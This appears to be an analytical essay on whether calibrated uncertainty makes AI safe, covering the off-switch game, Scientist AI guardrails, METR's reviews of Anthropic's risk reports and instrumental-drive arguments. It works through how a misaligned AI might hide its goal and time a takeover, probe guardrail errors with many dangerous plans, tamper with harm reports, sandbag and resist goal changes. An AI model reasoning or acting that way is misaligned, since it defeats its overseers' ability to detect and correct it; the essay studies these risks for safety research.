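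Carlsmith concedes that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied results into an accurate judgement of risk. He hopes that, for the first agents to match top human researchers, this step will not need much new conceptual work from AI. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about this step. Having humans do it would remove some sources of error, but they would still be combining results that share assumptions, and they would bring shared biases of their own.

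There is also no dependable way yet to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would then design better ones. But if those tests measure honesty poorly, the agent learns only to predict their flawed results.

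Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it and identify the claim that their disagreement depends on. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues object that many of the smaller questions would still need judgement, and that current methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

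They suggest trying such methods on problems with known answers. For example, agents could continue research projects that people have already finished, if the results are too recent to be in the agents' training data. In another experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would use agents to look for them. These experiments would begin to replace argument with measurement, and they are close to what Carlsmith hopes automated research will provide.

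### The dispute over "slop"

Alignment researchers had an earlier version of this debate, about "slop", meaning AI output that looks good but doesn't hold up. In the scenario they discussed, training makes AI systems convincing faster than it makes them truthful. A company adopts persuasive but inadequate safety measures, keeps building stronger systems, and ends up with one that is scheming. Better ideas exist, but they get lost among all the plausible ones.

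One defender of the argument watched a software developer try an AI tool for building applications. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples but had lost almost all enthusiasm a few hours later. The defender fears that future tools will be good enough to impress people for months or years before the faults appear.

Critics replied that slop is just what weak AI produces (the fourth view covers the general claim that more capable AI makes fewer errors). They asked why an AI whose safety ideas sound good but fail would have better ideas for building stronger AI. Defenders answered that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model's performance and discard the changes that don't, but they have no quick test of whether a safety measure will hold up in a much more capable system. An AI could therefore be very useful for building its successor but unreliable in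 judging whether that successor is safe. This seems a good answer to the objection as the critics put it, and it relies on the same difference in feedback that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

The critics also raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that companies may build dangerous systems whether their AI assistants offer false solutions or report that they have none. They add that some people already believe in false solutions without any help from AI. The defenders accepted that their argument depends on how developers would react to an honest "I don't know". Better calibrated research agents would then reduce the danger only if someone with the power to stop a project took the uncertainty they report seriously.

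The two sides also disagreed about how much reducing slop would speed up the arrival of dangerous abilities, given that an AI that reasons more reliably is also more capable in other ways. One participant imagined gaining three days of progress on safety for each day by which dangerous abilities arrived sooner. A critic thought the ratio would be one to one, but neither had measurements to support their figure.

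### Judging a real assessment

Companies already publish overall safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its section on misalignment on eight claims. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is still unknown to Anthropic. The report gives four arguments for this claim. Experience with earlier models and the results of Anthropic's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training and a look at how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

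None of the four is enough to support "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends partly on how independent they are. One possible link is a limitation the report lists, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the alignment tests are weaker evidence than they seem, and the experience with earlier models probably is too. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude is from the same family as the models being assessed.

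In METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

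They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An assessment that misses many dangerous models can reach the same reassuring conclusion as one that catches most of them, but its conclusion is worth much less. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of new models are dangerous and that an assessment clears 95% of the safe ones. If it also clears 60% of the dangerous ones, a model that passes still has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous. If it clears only 5% of the dangerous ones, the chance falls to 0.6%.

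Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review also lacked any evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR states that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. However, when METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's research in November, the company redacted the most important evidence. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that a group that relies on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it.

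METR has nevertheless publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report and accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate.

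In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. To fill that gap, it relied partly on the fact that the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, but gathering it for a model that could cause one would be a dangerous experiment, which the assessment was supposed to make unnecessary.

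## The view that calibrated uncertainty can keep powerful AI safe

Defenders of the third view want AI systems that accurately estimate the chance that an action will do harm, and a rule that blocks the action or leaves it to a person when that chance is too high. The systems don't need to be right about everything. Much of the defenders' work is mathematical, so readers can see exactly which assumptions each guarantee depends on.

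### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure how good it would be for the human, who knows whether it is good. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

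Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better by 5 points, because the human stops the bad action and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a human who always decides correctly, and that it does better whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, since the human would press it only if the action were bad.

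If the robot is overconfident and puts the chance of a good result at 0.99, it expects 9.4 points from acting and 9.9 from asking first, before subtracting anything for the delay. It therefore acts whenever the delay would take away more than 0.5 points. If the delay takes away 1 point, the overconfident robot acts and gets 4 points on average, while a well-calibrated robot asks and gets 8.

When the possible loss is enormous, even a very confident robot should ask before acting. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1,000,000 points and asking has a 1-point penalty. A robot that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 would still ask, because before the penalty it would expect asking to be worth about 10 points more than acting. It would skip asking only if it put the chance below about one in a million, an estimate that is very hard for anyone to check.

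Overconfidence also makes the robot less tolerant of human error. If the human decides wrongly in a fixed share of cases, the well-calibrated robot should defer as long as that share is below 36%, while the robot that is 99% sure stops deferring at 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine should sometimes ignore people, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their own model, people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

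Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies, so designers can't solve the problem by making robots as doubtful as possible. A robot that put the chance of a good result at only 0.5 would switch itself off if asking meant losing 6 points, and so miss the 4 points it could have earned by acting. Overconfident agents are hard to correct, but too much doubt makes an agent ineffective, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

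All of this depends on the robot trying to benefit the human. A robot with some other aim could use accurate predictions of the human's choices to work out when to disable the switch. Even a well-meaning robot might disable the switch if it had another way to learn whether an action is good and could then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this general kind obeys shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of these would often fail in practice: that people never ask for a shutdown when none is needed, and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

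### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a machine's reason to defer can disappear if a programmer makes a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a machine learns what a person wants from what the person does. The off-switch game belongs to this family.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. In one machine in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In 5% of cases, the risky action is harmful and the machine is faulty. The machine then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, which loses the human 2.5 points on average. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9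 points, so on average the human is worse off for using the machine.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty machine still learns something from an instruction to shut down, but it expects to gain either 2 or 54 by carrying on, so nothing it can learn would make shutting down look best. It correctly gives each possibility a 50% probability, but the part of its model that it treats as certain is wrong.

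If programmers hard-code the machine to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that finds a way around the button will use it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes machines that work properly shut down too. Setting the reward so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown leaves the outcome to chance, because any small benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the machine avoid it.

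Testing the machine's predictions first may not catch the fault either. Carey describes a machine that observes a person repeatedly choosing the better of two actions but records both actions as the same one. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, so it passes the test. Once it starts acting alone, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the machine would never shut down when instructed to, even though its predictions were always correct.

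To rely on uncertainty alone, designers would need a system that was "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", and Carey thinks the necessary calculations are intractable. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, and which works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. Researchers still debate what such a mechanism should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the common requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its shutdown.

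### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most ambitious plan for a machine that stays uncertain about its own model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One component generates theories that could explain the evidence, and the other uses those theories to give the probability of any answer to a question. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing the idea.

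The system would consider all plausible theories instead of committing to the best one. Each theory gets a weight, which reflects how plausible it was beforehand and how well it has predicted the evidence. If an AI agent proposed releasing an engineered microbe to break down plastic waste, the theories might look like this, with invented figures:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm if the theory is true | Weight × chance |
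|---|---|---|---|
| The microbe dies out quickly | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| It spreads locally | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| It displaces vital soil bacteria | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

A system that used only the most likely theory would report a 0.1% chance of harm. One that averaged over all three theories would report 1.4%, mostly because of a theory that is probably false. If the operators set a limit of 1%, the averaging system would block the release and the other would allow it.

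In this role the system is a guardrail that checks what another AI is about to do. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use it for scientific research and for developing more capable AI safely. They argue that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single correct solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. However, extra computation can't supply missing evidence, so a system that had learned perfectly from poor data could still be badly wrong about a new danger.

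### A bound on the chance of harm

Averaging can understate the risk when one of the less likely theories is correct. If the microbe really does displace soil bacteria, the true chance of harm is 90%, far above the reported 1.4%. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore look for an upper limit on the chance of harm according to the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

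It first shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose nearly all its weight. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight (its prior) of 0.01 and the accepted chance that the guarantee fails is δ = 0.05, then with at least 95% probability its weight never falls below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, however much evidence arrives.

The reason is that 1 divided by the true theory's weight, a number that starts at 100, does not rise on average when the true theory is generating the evidence. The paper compares this number to a share price that offers no expected profit. For the weight to fall to 0.0005, the number would have to rise twentyfold, to 2,000. If that happened more than 5% of the time, someone who bought at 100 and sold at 2,000 would make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average.

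The limit on harm follows in one step. The true theory's weight multiplied by the chance of harm it predicts can't exceed the largest such product for any theory. Dividing by the lowest weight that the true theory is likely to have gives Proposition 4.3 of the paper:

Chance of harm under the true theory ≤ (largest value of weight × chance of harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action the agent considers. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list, that its prior is above zero, and that the theories can be numbered one by one, even if there are infinitely many. Anyone using the limit must also be able to calculate the weights, define harm, and set a lower bound on the true theory's prior.

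### How cautious the rule must be

With these figures, the division multiplies the largest product by 2,000. For the microbe, the largest product is 0.009, so the limit on the chance of harm is 18, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a chance of harm of at most 1%, every theory's product must be at most 0.000005.

| Theory's present weight | Highest chance of harm it may predict |
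|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 200 |

Even if the system is almost certain of a theory, the action is allowed only if the chance of disaster under that theory is at most 1/2,000 of the limit. A theory under which disaster is certain blocks the action unless the theory's weight is at most 1 in 200,000.

A prior of 0.01 is also high for the true theory, because a system that considers every describable theory must give most of them tiny priors. A common method halves a theory's prior for each extra bit in its description. A theory 20 bits (less than three letters of ordinary text) longer than the simplest one then starts with about a millionth of the simplest theory's prior. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, the multiplier would be 20 million.

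Bengio and colleagues also prove a sharper result, Proposition 4.5, which never gives a figure above 1. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that holds at least a small minimum share of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. The limit is then the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory on this shortlist. With the same prior and δ, the minimum share must be below 0.0005, so a theory with roughly one two-thousandth of the total weight can be enough to rule out an action. The microbe would still fail, because the soil theory's 1% weight is well above that minimum and the theory predicts a 90% chance of harm. Calculating the shortlist is also much harder than calculating the weights.

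The researchers tested such rules in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent considered up to 1,024 theories of how the rewards worked, and the true one was always among them. With a very low share, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high share, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At shares in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse.

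This result is discouraging for the bound as a practical tool, since the game was far simpler than any real decision and had no missing theories. It is more encouraging for simple averaging, which led to no deaths when the researchers set a low limit on the chance of harm per action. But averaging lacks the bound's worst-case guarantee, and in this game the theories and their starting weights were correct.

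### If the truth is not on the list

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows what can happen when the true explanation is missing. Imagine a Bayesian warning system that includes only two explanations, a missile attack and ordinary equipment faults. As before, the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100,000, and the system would detect 99% of attacks. Suppose that, under its model of equipment faults, the pattern seen that night has a one in a billion chance of appearing on a peaceful day. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of an attack at 99.99%. If the system also includes sunlight reflecting off clouds, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the pattern, the probability of an attack drops to about 1%.

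More evidence would not necessarily correct the first system. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those being considered and the observations are independent, weight shifts towards whichever theories best predict the observations. The theory that best predicts thousands of quiet nights may still be badly wrong about the one dangerous night.

Their later work tries to avoid this by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, which would include sunlight on clouds. But no computer can examine every such theory, so the system would use a second model to generate a few relevant explanations for each question. If that model never generates the sunlight explanation, the language's ability to express it makes little practical difference.

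The probabilities would also be approximate, because a neural network would estimate them, and an agent might exploit the errors. If a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 100, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 different dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that has learned which kinds of dangerous plan the guardrail wrongly passes would need fewer attempts. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

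### What the 2026 paper adds

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the same research programme, addresses a different danger, that training might give the predictor hidden goals. A predictor with such a goal could misreport risks to achieve it. The paper's main remedy is never to reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Training compares those answers only with what a fixed dataset and a prior imply. The system may predict the consequences of its own predictions, but training does not favour one consequence over another.

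A separate program decides whether to release each answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. That risk of harm is far too high, so the program returns no prediction.

The paper's central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

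Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users to cause such a harm. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

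They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example shows how much independence matters. If a single false belief about how people become suicidal caused every one of the errors, there could be a 1% chance of all 10,000 occurring together. Researchers also can't directly calculate C or R. They could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

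The paper's guarantee excludes honest mistakes that come from a lack of data or computing power and aren't coordinated. It also measures danger by the probabilities that the data and prior support, so it doesn't cover cases where those probabilities are wrong. For example, a predictor could count as safe if it faithfully reported a 99.99% chance of a nuclear attack because it had no information that sunlight on clouds can look like a missile launch. The strongest formal result for the third view therefore doesn't cover the kind of accident that defenders of the first view worry about most.

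The guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors. LawZero acknowledges that the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle but has no preference for upholding it. Any protection therefore comes from the people who define harm and set the limit.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in this design. This reasonably summarizes the argument about hidden goals, because a predictor that coordinated false answers would also be less accurate. The guardrail still has a downside, since it becomes less useful as it refuses more often.

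### Predicting statements and predicting truth

A language model trained to predict text learns what people are likely to write, which can differ from what is true. A model trained on physics books from 1880 would be very confident that light travels through the aether. That confidence could be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what a physicist of the time would write next, even though the claim about light is wrong.

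Asking the model to make only true statements doesn't ensure that it will. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that people who are told to state the truth still say false things, because they lie or are mistaken. A model that accurately predicts what follows such a request will therefore predict some falsehoods.

The 2026 paper deals with this by labelling direct measurements, the results of computer programs and mathematical proofs in the data as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the system learns that a textbook asserted in 1880 that the aether exists, and must estimate separately whether it does. Ideally it would also try to explain why so many people made the same claim.

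Whether sources reached a claim independently can change the conclusion a great deal. Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and textbooks are right four times out of five. If ten textbooks make the claim independently, the odds that it is true are about a million to one, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only four to one. A predictor that can't tell copying from independent discovery will be extremely confident in widely repeated errors.

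The method also needs someone to sort the data correctly. Many physicists in 1880, for example, might have wrongly listed the aether among established facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but provide no completed algorithm for it. They expect true facts to become the system's preferred explanations because one fact can account for many separate statements, but they present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

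Even good sorting may not settle what "true" means in the system's answers. The system could learn to answer with what a well-informed person would say, which would match the truth wherever people are right. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". The 2026 design requires the system to state its reasons in words and checks whether they support its answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since some of what a model knows may never appear in words.

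A similar problem arises with records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes a report of harm predict the same data. An agent could exploit the difference by tampering with the reports. The 2024 paper's cautious shortlist offers some protection, because it is very likely to keep both theories if the share is low enough. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the shortlist can then block the first attempt.

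### Usefulness and timing

A guardrail that blocks an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that other situations need a separate analysis. Nuclear command is one such situation, since officers who dismiss a real warning may lose the chance to protect anyone. Running a power grid is another, since an AI that refuses to disconnect some customers when demand is about to exceed supply may cause a blackout for all of them.

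Long tasks are also harder to keep safe because small risks add up. Limiting the risk of harm to 1% per action allows a 63% chance of harm over 100 actions. Agents that work for days need much stricter limits, which block more harmless actions. The 2026 paper sets a separate limit for the whole course of use but leaves open how to derive the limit on each action from it.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a mentor could reduce excessive caution by demonstrating harmless behaviour. This might work for routine tasks, but it helps less with new ones, where nobody has shown which actions are harmless. A company that used the guardrail would also face competitors whose agents did more because they had no such guardrail.

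The method may also come too late. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to begin by further training an existing model to serve as a guardrail, and to develop a Scientist AI from scratch over the longer term. They warned that only the weaker, short-term version might be ready before AI systems became hard to control. That version would start with the existing model's calibration and human errors.

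They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. This is hard to meet when companies are already using AI to develop their agents faster. LawZero's 2026 paper offers a formal argument and proposes experiments to test its assumptions, but it doesn't report a trained system. Until one exists, nobody can say whether Scientist AI would match the most capable agents, or how much useful work its guardrail would let them do.

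## The view that capable AI will correct its beliefs and the danger lies in its goals

Defenders of the third view want to build accurate self-doubt into AI, but defenders of the fourth expect capable AI to acquire it anyway, because false beliefs get in the way of almost any goal. The lasting danger would then be the AI's goals, and if those are harmful, accurate beliefs make the AI better at achieving them. Work on calibration might even remove a warning that people need.

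### Why almost any aim calls for true beliefs

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model themselves, improve themselves and behave more like the rational agents of economic theory, unless something counteracts these tendencies. The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. False beliefs about openings or its own hardware would make it win fewer games, so it has a reason to correct them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a system's irrationalities as "opportunities for self-improvement".

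The robot would treat its goal differently. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess, which is a bad outcome judged by its current goal. A capable AI therefore has a reason to correct its false beliefs but also to protect its goals, including bad ones.

Part of the case for this view is that inconsistent beliefs lead to losing bets. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay one dollar whatever the weather. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, Omohundro says that markets and evolution penalize only the errors that some rival is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses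 and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix.

The betting argument supports consistent beliefs better than accurate ones. If a warning system reports a 99% chance of attack and a 1% chance of no attack, betting on its probabilities can't guarantee a loss, because they add up to 100%. This holds even if the true chance of attack is 1%. Poor calibration leads to losses only on average. An AI that is 90% confident in claims that are true 60% of the time will pay 90 cents for tickets worth 60 cents on average, and it can learn from its losses only if it sees how the bets turn out.

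In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a more general case. He measures the value of information by how much better an agent's best decision turns out, on average, when the agent has the information. Suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. A reliable chip design would give it 100 trillion digits. An experimental design has a 40% chance of giving it 200 trillion and otherwise gives none. The experimental design would average 80 trillion, so the AI would choose the reliable one. If a test could show in advance whether the experimental design works, the AI would average 140 trillion digits (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100), so the test is worth 40 trillion digits to it. An AI that wanted to cure as many patients as possible would make the same kind of calculation.

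Bostrom notes that this incentive has limits. Information that would change no decision is useless to such an agent, and learning takes time and storage. An agent that never bets loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and one with reliable expert advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. So a capable AI has a reason to correct the beliefs that matter to its aims, but may leave the rest uncorrected. Bostrom thinks the incentive is very strong for the kind of AI that defenders of this view fear most, one with almost unlimited aims that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

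### Why knowledge does not supply good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that an AI with accurate beliefs would also come to see that harming people is wrong. According to the thesis, an AI could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was, even a goal as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to David Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent.

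Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An AI might be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other ability needed to understand those facts. However, the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Designers might succeed in giving an AI a concern for people. How often training produces harmful goals instead depends on the training methods, which the thesis does not cover.

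Good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates with people because that is its best way of getting more digits of pi. Once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating immediately. Until then, people's safety would depend on the AI's estimate of its chances of succeeding.

### A model of when a misaligned AI would act

A small model shows how calibration affects the timing. Suppose that a misaligned AI could try to seize control from its developers. By its own standards, success is worth 100 points, carrying on with its ordinary work is worth 75, and a failed attempt, after which people shut it down, is worth 0. It tries when its estimated chance of success is above a threshold:

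Threshold = (value of waiting − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure)

The threshold here is 75%. The developers release five generations of the AI, all with the same harmful goal and each more likely to succeed than the last. One version of the AI estimates its chances accurately, while another overestimates them by 50 percentage points, with its estimates capped at 100%.

| Generation | True chance of success | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
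|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Estimates 10%, waits | Estimates 60%, waits |
| 2 | 30% | Estimates 30%, waits | Estimates 80%, tries |
| 3 | 50% | Estimates 50%, waits | Estimates 100%, tries |
| 4 | 70% | Estimates 70%, waits | Estimates 100%, tries |
| 5 | 90% | Estimates 90%, tries | Estimates 100%, tries |

The overconfident AI makes its first attempt in the second generation, when it has a 70% chance of failing and revealing its goal. The well-calibrated AI gives no sign of its goal until the fifth generation, when it has a 90% chance of succeeding.

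The value of the early warning depends on what people do with it. If they always fix the goal after a failed attempt, the overconfident AI has a 30% chance of ever taking control, compared with 90% for the well-calibrated one. If each failure has an even chance of leading to a fix, the overconfident AI's chance rises to 55%. If people never fix the goal, later generations try again and the chance rises to 99%, higher than the well-calibrated AI's.

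The well-calibrated AI also gives people more time to discover its goal by other means, such as testing. If they had a 31% chance of finding and fixing the goal at each step from the second generation to the fifth, the AI's chance of taking control would also fall to about 30%. The argument that calibration is dangerous therefore depends on people learning more from failed attempts than from their own tests.

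By the same reasoning, a period without incidents is less reassuring if misaligned models are well calibrated. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. If 70% of misaligned models would fail visibly within a year, and no other model would, a year without incident lowers that chance to about 3%. If misaligned models are well calibrated and only 5% of them would fail visibly, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

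An AI this patient and this successful would need discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose it has ten opportunities, one with a 90% chance of success and nine with a 10% chance. A well-calibrated AI that can't tell them apart gives each an 18% chance and never acts. One that can tell them apart acts only on the opportunity with a 90% chance.

Competition can bring back some of the warnings. Waiting is worth less if a rival AI with different aims might act first. If the value of waiting drops from 75 points to 40, the threshold falls to 40%, and even the well-calibrated AI tries in the third generation, when it has a 50% chance of success.

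### Warnings from failed attempts

Barkan and colleagues found that language models overestimate their chances of success, and they think this limits the present danger from several kinds of misalignment. For example, an AI that aimed for a low score to seem less able than it is would have to predict which questions it could answer. If it were overconfident, it would probably score far enough below its target for people to notice. They warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models.

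A commenter on a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, raises the same idea. The commenter expects the first misaligned AIs that try to take control to misjudge their chances and fail partway, which would give people more warnings than the usual takeover stories suggest.

A visible failure can change minds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had followed arguments about AI risk for years and found some convincing. Until the break-in, though, they remained sceptical deep down that people could lose control of AI in the next few years. This is one person's reaction, and it doesn't show whether the agents had misjudged their chances.

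Leaving AI systems overconfident so that they fail in public would be a strange policy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion was suspicious of any argument for letting a smaller disaster happen for the greater good. Developers can also look for warnings in controlled experiments, for instance by leaving out part of a model's safety training and seeing whether it starts to describe harmful plans.

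### Whether a capable AI would notice its overconfidence

Hua claimed that overconfidence in the first AI systems able to transform society is a neglected danger to human survival, even if their goals are fine. A critic replied that any AI capable enough to threaten the whole world would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it, which would be easy because it would only have to lower its confidence in all its beliefs. An AI that didn't do this would keep wasting effort on research that fails, and so would struggle to build anything dangerous.

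Another commenter answered that this works only where the AI can find out whether it was right. An AI that predicts blood-test results from patients' symptoms can check thousands of old records, measure its bias and adjust for it. It can't do this where the true answers are hard to get. It may also never have checked its judgement on a subject that mattered little until the world changed. This commenter gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first dangerous AIs will be much worse than humans at learning from their mistakes.

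Hua and the critic were partly arguing about different faults. The critic meant overconfidence about everything, and accepted that an AI might make poor predictions where it had little data. If it does, the critic's argument is little reassurance about the subjects that matter most here, such as whether a new AI system is safe, because few of the answers are available in advance. Hua's later, narrower worry was that people will probably use early AI to build superintelligence, and that this AI may not know that it doesn't understand how to make the superintelligence safe. This worry is close to the second view, and the critic's reply is a much weaker answer to it than to the broader one.

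### Overconfident people with great power

Powerful people are a counterexample to the idea that capable agents correct their beliefs. Napoleon was one of the most able generals in history, but he invaded Russia in 1812 and lost most of his army. Large banks employed many people to measure risk before 2008, and several still nearly collapsed when US house prices fell. *AI prediction case study 5* uses humans as a counterexample to Omohundro's argument, pointing out that people don't often try to become more rational and that some specifically avoid it.

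The critic on LessWrong thinks selection explains most such cases. Suppose 1,000 bold entrepreneurs each stake everything on a venture with a 1% chance of success, and 1,000 cautious ones refuse. About ten of the bold ones become very rich and none of the cautious ones do, but the other 990 bold ones lose everything. Overconfidence can therefore be common among powerful people without being useful to them.

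This explains the counterexample, but the danger remains because selection can work on AI systems too. Suppose 20 systems could each try to seize control, and each has an independent 5% chance of badly overestimating its prospects. There is a 64% chance that at least one does, and an overconfident system is likely to act first. An overconfident system could therefore cause trouble even if the typical system is well calibrated.

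The critic also argued that people often say "overconfident" when they mean "wrong", and expected that few safety decisions would change if everyone who builds AI became a little less sure of everything. The critic seems right about many disputes over AI, but the argument does little to support the fourth view, because a specific false belief in a powerful AI could be as harmful as general overconfidence and harder for the AI to notice.

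Omohundro's defenders can reply that a self-improving AI could inspect and rewrite its own mind, which people can't do. That may be true of some future AI. For now, developers decide most of what training corrects, and they may not correct an AI's mistaken beliefs.

### Training and irreversible mistakes

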